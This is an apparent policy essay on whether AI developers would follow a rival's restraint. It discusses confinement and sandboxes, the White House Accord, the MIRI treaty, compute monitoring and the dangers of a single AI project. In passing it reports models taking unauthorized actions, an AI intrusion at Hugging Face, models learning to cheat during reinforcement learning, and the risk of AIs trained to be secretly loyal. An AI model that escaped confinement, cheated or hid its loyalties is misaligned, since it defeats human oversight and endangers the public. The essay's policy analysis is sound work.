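OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written competition into their frameworks. OpenAI's version of April 2025 covers the case in which another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
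- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties the minimum safeguards to those of a careless rival. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival releasing a comparable model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the condition. Every other developer with the same clause could then do the same, so one bad release could weaken safeguards across the industry even if every company kept its written commitments.

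Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. It warned that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception, more than a year before the company dropped its promise to pause.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for misuse, because if criminals can already get help with an attack from one model, a second that offers the same help adds little danger. But the reasoning works badly for escapes, because every unconfined model is a separate source of accidents. A company therefore has good reason to keep its sandboxes sealed even if its competitors leave theirs open, and a framework could exempt confinement from any such clause.

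OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause. In September, Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe, and did not make this conditional on rivals. But OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much discretion such a promise leaves it. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* classed the model as critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. They may well have been adequate, but OpenAI both defined "adequate" and judged whether it had met the definition, so the release gives rivals little proof of restraint.

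### Did anyone slow down when OpenAI did?

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, but there is no clear case of a rival slowing down because of it. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links this to the misbehaviour of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests almost four weeks before OpenAI announced a training pause, and in August it saw no need for a wider pause. At the beginning of September, Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". No rival is known to have joined in when OpenAI halted work on its strongest models later that month.

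OpenAI's August and September pauses were not a very good test of whether other developers would follow. OpenAI disclosed the August pause only after imposing it, so competitors could not have planned to stop at the same time. The September pause was short, and OpenAI was repairing its own systems rather than inviting others to stop.

Developers responded to news of danger much faster than to a rival's restraint. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic was searching its own records, probably because the disclosure revealed a risk that Anthropic shared. Promptly disclosing accidents may therefore change rivals' behaviour more than pausing silently, because it changes how worthwhile they think racing is.

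A better test began on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would delay the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it, because it needed better safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train others. CyberScoop interprets the delay as an attempt to prompt other companies to call for a larger halt, and reports that Anthropic does not intend to hold back while competitors overtake it. After only a few days, it is too early to judge whether other companies will respond.

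Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That suggests a short delay may hurt a leading company less than the 0 in the table implies. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

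### Who has least reason to follow?

Developers that are behind have less to gain from joint confinement, because it tends to keep everyone in the same order. If the leader confines itself and they do not, they can catch up. The leader may therefore value racing alone at 3, while a company in fourth place values it at 5. The fourth-place company then races whatever the leader does. The leader can predict this, so it expects 0 from confining alone and 2 from racing, and it races too. One developer with a strong enough reason to race can undo the cooperation even if everyone else would prefer to confine.

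The gap is small enough for a delay to matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. More recently, Schneier put open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A confined project that took an extra year would end up five months behind if the followers kept their pace. But comparisons of public models probably understate the gap, because the leading companies have stronger models internally.

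The followers might also slow down. Companies that are behind save time by learning from the leaders' published methods and by training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A confined developer that published less and released its models later would limit both. The followers could still catch up, but it would take time because they would have to do more of the research themselves.

A company that is behind may still support a slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) links to coverage reporting that Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's September call for one. Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing statement in July. A general slowdown can even help a company that is catching up, provided it applies mainly to the leaders, but supporting one is very different from agreeing to confine one's own models.

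To follow a company that confined its strongest models, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to give up the product that attracts their users. They can train and test a model in a sealed sandbox, and they have good reason to, since an escape would harm them as well. But publishing the weights ends the confinement, because anyone who downloads them can run the model with an internet connection and remove its safeguards.

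Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that it would not switch to closed models, and that keeping technology closed gives companies only a temporary advantage. Models have become more capable since then, and he may have changed his mind. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those that had carried out the attack.

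OpenAI does not want safety rules to restrict open models indirectly. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and would apply the strictest rules only to the few well-funded companies that build the most capable systems. That would spare small developers a burden their models do not yet justify. But a model that matches today's best next year will be able to do the same damage even if better models exist by then, so the rules would have to depend on what a model can do rather than on how it ranks.

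Chinese companies have accepted some safety measures. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set in December 2024. The domestic commitments cover testing, security and transparency, but not slowing down. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on Anthropic's June proposal stresses that a company which stops alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. The commentary does not speak for any company, but it shows that Chinese readers understood the American argument against pausing alone and can just as easily apply it to themselves.

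Each side also has reason to doubt the other's motives. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he supports restrictions on selling chips to China. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that American restraint is meant to preserve an American lead. Even if an American company confined itself sincerely, its example alone would probably not persuade Chinese rivals.

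### The physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974

Scientists have tried before to hold back dangerous research by agreement. In early 1939, soon after scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause others. He feared that Germany would build a bomb. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of the journals.

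Joliot's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his allies then tried to arrange a joint delay in publication, and several American and British physicists were willing to accept it. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. In April his team published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. Within days, German scientists were writing to their government about the possible military uses of uranium.

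A year later, after war had broken out in Europe, physicists in America did manage to keep quiet. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee that could hold them back, and Szilard's results on graphite, a material useful for building reactors, stayed secret. But a rival that notices others have stopped publishing may speed up its own research instead of following. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a programme.

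The biologists had more success. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria might spread genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They kept a few kinds of experiment off limits.

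The biologists gave up fairly little by waiting. The pause covered only some experiments, and they knew a conference would soon reconsider it. Most of them depended on a few public funders, which could refuse to pay for work that ignored the rules. They had no products to sell yet, and nobody expected an enemy to win a war with the results. The people asking for restraint were also leaders in the field who would give up experiments of their own. Berg had already postponed one in 1971.

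Szilard had none of these advantages. Physicists were competing for one of the great discoveries of the century, some of them feared a German bomb, and he could offer no end date. His plan also required everyone to cooperate, because a single published paper could reveal the secret. The biologists' pause, by contrast, would still have been useful if one laboratory had broken it, because each postponed experiment removed one chance of an accident.

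The biologists' restraint weakened once they began competing. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a genetic tool before it had the certification that American rules required. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved tool, but the episode shows how quickly competition for something valuable can weaken scientists' commitment to rules they recently accepted.

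Each developer that seals its sandboxes removes one source of accidents even if others refuse, as with the biologists' pause. Slowing down is more like Szilard's plan, because a single developer that refuses can use the time to catch up. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the biologists did, they have no common funder, and their governments see each other as rivals. They are likely to copy measures that take little time or money, or that protect them from their own models, especially after an accident. If a measure would delay them by months, a leader's example will probably persuade only those that already wanted to slow down.

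## Could law or treaty bind those who would not follow?

A law can bind a company that ignores its rivals' example, but only if the company works or sells within the government's jurisdiction. A treaty can bind companies beyond that jurisdiction if its members can detect cheating and are willing to respond to it. So far the United States has a voluntary accord with its leading developers, several ideas for legislation and some tentative contacts with China.

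### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that those controls work, and third, an outside auditor should check them independently. Fourth, a committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

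These controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover the stage when confinement has to begin. But the accord doesn't call for an isolated network or limit speed.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the controls, which the auditors will check against, are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027.

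Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government has a little leverage over companies that break such promises, because American consumer law forbids businesses to deceive their customers. A company that advertised audits and then skipped them might face a case, but a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not have deceived anyone.

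A separate federal scheme for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary. It was still secret in September, and in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Rivals who have not read the rules can take little reassurance from a company's compliance with them.

The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A law would bind companies that did not sign, and would keep the six signatories from leaving when the commitments became burdensome.

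### Amodei's five principles for a law

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, summarises its five principles:

- Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers examine models, and can block internal training as well as release.
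- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds until its safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block internal training would help confinement most, because testers could refuse to let a run start until the sandbox was sealed. No American authority has that power under the accord.

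The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. If a company trained a better model every four months, the newest model could help with research for about 88 percent of that time with a 14-day wait, 50 percent with a 60-day wait, and 25 percent with a 90-day wait. The previous model could keep working throughout, so the wait would slow the feedback from each generation to the next without stopping it. The extra weeks would also give evaluators a chance to find problems before the model had shaped its successor.

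Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor, which would leave states free to set stricter rules. It is very uncertain whether Congress will pass one. Parekh recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's first essay and that Washington called the idea a hoax. Karpf does not trust Amodei to set the pace but agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, and argues that regulation can change those incentives.

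Such a law would largely settle whether American companies such as Meta and xAI would follow, because it would require them to wait. It would have much less effect on a developer that trains its models in China.

### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Companies that want to slow down together before Congress acts must consider competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally rule agreements between competitors to restrict output illegal without asking whether they did any good, and a pact to release fewer or weaker models looks a lot like such an agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and executives who take part in a cartel can go to prison.

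A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss prices with a customer who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that an industry that thinks competition is harmful must take its argument to Congress.

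Even an agreement with a state government can prompt a federal investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the inquiry a few months later without taking action, but by then other companies had seen the risk.

The law allows some cooperation. Companies may publish safety research and jointly ask the government for rules, and courts usually judge technical standards by their effects. A company may also slow down by itself. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies each adopt common limits on their models, and not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes companies doing this individually. Acting individually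 is legally safer than making a pact, but if the companies had discussed the limits beforehand, a plaintiff could argue that they had an unwritten pact. The accord's regular meetings on safety standards carry a similar risk if participants discuss release dates.

Congress could pass a narrow exemption from competition law for safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives companies that keep to them a defence against competition suits. Critics call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, and they have a point, since an exemption would let the companies write the terms. A law that imposes the same wait on everyone avoids this problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other and so need no exemption.

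### How the MIRI treaty would work

The most detailed draft of an international agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment research needs, possibly decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

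The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only when all members agreed. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, subject to either country's veto.

The treaty's main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
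| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the ban below the level of leading models in 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They also limit further training because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of those are open-weight models that cannot be recalled by treaty.

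For a run in the middle range, the developer hands over its training code and gives inspectors supervised access to its data. One American and one Chinese inspector must be at the site, and both must approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it finds worrying behaviour. It can also make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

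The next part of the treaty would make secret training difficult. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move them into declared facilities. It would have to register the chips' serial numbers where available, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

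A cap on computing is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less computing, so the treaty also restricts research on better training methods and on anything that would undermine its verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for states to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

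Treaty members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy, visa bans and sanctions. States outside the treaty would face controls on buying chips and the machines that make them. If these measures failed, members could try to disrupt the offending project, which would be easier because most of its chips would be in known places.

The treaty could end when alignment research had succeeded consistently for several years and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. A joint project could therefore eventually replace the treaty, which would give the project time to form and keep competitors from overtaking it.

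The council's decision rule is a weak point. If the council deadlocks, the limits stay as they are, which helps when one country wants to loosen them. But the limits will need to fall as algorithms improve, and either country could block that too. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may lower the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They consider the race more dangerous than the treaty even when it comes to abuse of power, because perhaps one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence.

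### The threat of sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed such an arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state that got far ahead in AI might dominate its rivals or lose control of its system. Either outcome would endanger the others, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start by spying, then covertly tamper with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles. A government that expects this has less to gain from a dash for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this standoff already exists.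 They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance what they would treat as a provocation, putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing some inspection.

The threat of sabotage is attractive because it does not depend on goodwill, but it does depend on good intelligence. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that a rival's project will leave it at the rival's mercy, and rates that loss at 100. Sabotage would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by 10, but the expected harm from retaliation is 15, so the government holds back. If it put the chance at 40 percent, sabotage would reduce the expected loss by 20, and it would strike. The decision therefore depends on an estimate that intelligence services are unlikely to get right to within 20 points. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps,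 and the decisive one may look like all the others from outside.

Confinement makes the estimate even harder. An air-gapped site with vetted staff and shielded walls is meant to keep out the spies and saboteurs on whom this kind of deterrence relies. Even if a state saw its site as a safety measure, a rival might see a project that it would soon be unable to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal therefore fits best with a facility that foreign inspectors can enter. *AI 2040* combines inspection with a deterrent threat of this kind.

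### Counting chips

Both the treaty and the threat rely on someone noticing a forbidden project. Computing power is the best thing to watch because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

Small ones are easier to hide. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection, along with training times calculated by assuming, as they do, that chips run at half their top speed.

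| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Chance of detection | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Low | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might never find it from outside. They would need sales records, informants or a mistake by the owners. A run of 10²⁶ operations is much harder to conceal, because a site small enough to escape notice would take years to complete it.

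Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Running a model for customers and training one by reinforcement learning can look alike, because the chips spend most of their time producing text in both cases. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first. They think secure features built into chips might allow remote checks after two to five years of development.

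*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to audit companies that are willing to disclose how they use their computing. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of work and the model involved. Auditors would then work out what share went to making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 percent without pacing to 20 percent with it. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, think determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with a 20 percent limit might use 26 percent, nearly a third more than allowed. This is accurate enough to reveal a company that ignores the limit, but not one that exceeds it slightly.

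### What happens to a fixed threshold

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 showed how quickly a computing threshold can go out of date. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

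California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 appear to fall below that threshold, though some were among the most capable in the world. Epoch AI listed Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶, and projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosure, however. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high.

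MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower, so it would still forbid these models, but the margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gains at about sixfold a year, which shortens this to about two and a half years. From then on, anyone could build a model like today's best, either legally with the inspectors' approval or illegally by running 16 undeclared chips for two years.

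Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven in one step. Another such invention could make a safe threshold unsafe before the council had met. These figures are the best argument for the treaty's unpopular limits on research. Without those limits, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers.

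Measuring the model instead of the computing avoids some of this. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, however much computing it took. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, despite a worse loss. The companies measure loss on different texts, so comparisons between companies are rough. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learned to cheat in 2026.

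Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of computing that goes to each kind of work, and proposes that outside evaluators check the numbers. These measures are closer to what people are worried about, but they are harder to use between rival states. A Chinese inspector could count chips in Texas without learning much about the models, but testing an unreleased model's abilities would reveal a good deal about it.

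Computing limits are still useful. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments. Unlike a threshold for single training runs, a limit on a company's total computing for research would slow that work even when each run is small.

### Covert projects

Even if inspectors traced 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, the rest might be enough for a covert project, depending on how many chips exist. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 300,000 would be untraced. At a single site, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four days, but a site that large would be easy to find. If they were split among 60 sites of 5,000, each site could complete such a run in about eight months.

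*AI 2040* says that intelligence services would very probably detect a covert project of serious size. It expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and ways of checking what an AI system is doing without exposing its secrets will make it possible to be very confident that no such project exists. Neither technology works that well today, so this confidence applies more to the end of the pause than to its beginning. Plan A holds back algorithms more than chips partly because a hidden project could use a leaked algorithm but not a rival's data centre.

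Anthropic's figures weaken this plan. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that Plan A could safely publish its research only because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to use it. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, smaller, less visible groups can use it too. Another forum member concluded that covert projects would be easier than the scenario assumes, and that the pause could not last as long.

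Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement covers only most of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest ones may have used more. The key unknown outside the companies is how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Hidden projects may also gain less from published methods than their rivals do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. A project with 1,000 hidden chips could copy the technique and get little of the benefit.

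A covert project is therefore likely to be slower than a declared one at first, but to become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. This is a reason to use a pause for urgent safety work rather than assume it will hold for decades.

### The United States and China

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a footnote to his second essay.

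A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it would not limit anyone's research. If an escaped American model broke into Chinese hospitals' computers, for instance, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack unless someone explained quickly. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but did not limit their missiles until 1972. The test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest data centres.

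Chinese companies got around earlier United States chip controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The United States now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

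Such controls can slow followers, which gives the leader more time to be cautious. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Controls also keep more of the world's chips where American inspectors can count them. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

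But the same controls make that agreement harder to reach. A treaty like MIRI's would ask China to register its chips, admit American inspectors and stop training its best models. Chinese officials have to judge whether Americans want safety or a permanent lead, and a new restriction two months after the hotline announcement suggests they want the lead. Controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, chips will be harder to count, because the supply chain will no longer run through a handful of companies in countries friendly to the United States.

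The United States might resolve the conflict by offering to lift the controls as part of a deal. In MIRI's draft, chip controls apply mainly to countries that stay outside, so China could gain access to monitored chips by joining. The offer is credible only if a president can deliver it. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. If Congress passes them without letting the president lift them for a country that accepts inspection, American negotiators will have much less to offer.

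## What new dangers would a single protected project create?

If negotiators overcame these obstacles, or one government went ahead without waiting for an agreement, there could be a single guarded project with no serious competitor at home. Its researchers would no longer have to race other companies. But a few people would control the most capable AI, outside critics would know little about the work, and other states might feel threatened by the project.

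### Who would control the only advanced AI?

Anyone who tries to seize a country unlawfully needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some coups have failed because too many of them refused. AI systems that could do this work and obeyed whoever ran them would weaken that check. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A rushed project may not have time to work out what those principles should be.

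Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how a single project would make a coup easier. The project's leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves, since no competitor would have anything similar and they would have no commercial reason to sell access. They could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or group while it appears to serve everyone, and few people outside the project would have the expertise to detect this. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, because a president has limited time to divide among them. The people who ran the AI and the people who ran the state would then be less able to check each other.

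Better design might limit these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that these measures would be enough. Competing companies sell access because they need the money to survive, but a monopoly would do so only because a rule required it, and its managers or the government could drop that rule. Forethought had also found no convincing plan for stopping the project from ignoring the rules once it was powerful enough. Sharing models also works against confinement, because any model that outside companies adapt has to leave the isolated network.

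Forethought disputes a possible defense of a single project, that power will end up in one place anyway as training grows more expensive and the leading company uses its AI to pull further ahead. If each developer spends $50 billion training a generation of models and the market for them is $120 billion, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) That would limit the leader's advantage, but it would again mean letting weights leave the company.

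Having more projects does not make every kind of coup harder. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that as strong hacking abilities spread to more developers and eventually to open models, a smaller group can cause serious political disruption. With a single project, fewer people would have access to these abilities, but those who did would have a greater advantage.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very uncertain. The answer depends heavily on how large the other risks are. Suppose a single project cut the risk of losing control of AI by three-tenths but added four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control were 10 percent, the project would reduce it by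 three points, which is too little to justify the project. If it were 30 percent, the reduction would be nine points, which is enough. Forethought puts the risk of losing control below 10 percent and doubts that centralising would reduce it much.

### Secrecy and the OpenAI dismissals

A confined project has good reasons to keep its methods and security arrangements secret, but the same secrecy would hide its mistakes. A government project could classify an incident like the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and other developers might never learn that they had the same fault.

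A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a conflict over confidential work. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported a company statement that an investigation had confirmed that three employees broke company policy. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They later published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

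According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

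OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

The public can't tell who is right, because the evidence is the information that OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling. A safety researcher can break a reasonable rule, and a company targeted by foreign spies has to enforce its rules. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Either way, employees who don't know exactly what the three are accused of doing will probably tell outside evaluators less.

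In a classified project, the researchers could have gone to prison for publishing their letter, and they would have had no rival frontier company to move to. Under a design like MAGIC, the treaty-based consortium with a monopoly on frontier training, they could not have done similar work anywhere.

Outside assessors with security clearances could replace some of the lost scrutiny. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version within 60 days. Such reports could reveal a pattern of ignored warnings even if they left out the technical details. But the government would decide what to leave out, and cleared assessors could not show their evidence to most other experts. METR had this problem on a smaller scale when it studied AI companies' risks.

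### Would a national project start the race it was meant to end?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for an American project is self-defeating. It assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China or Russia would then do.

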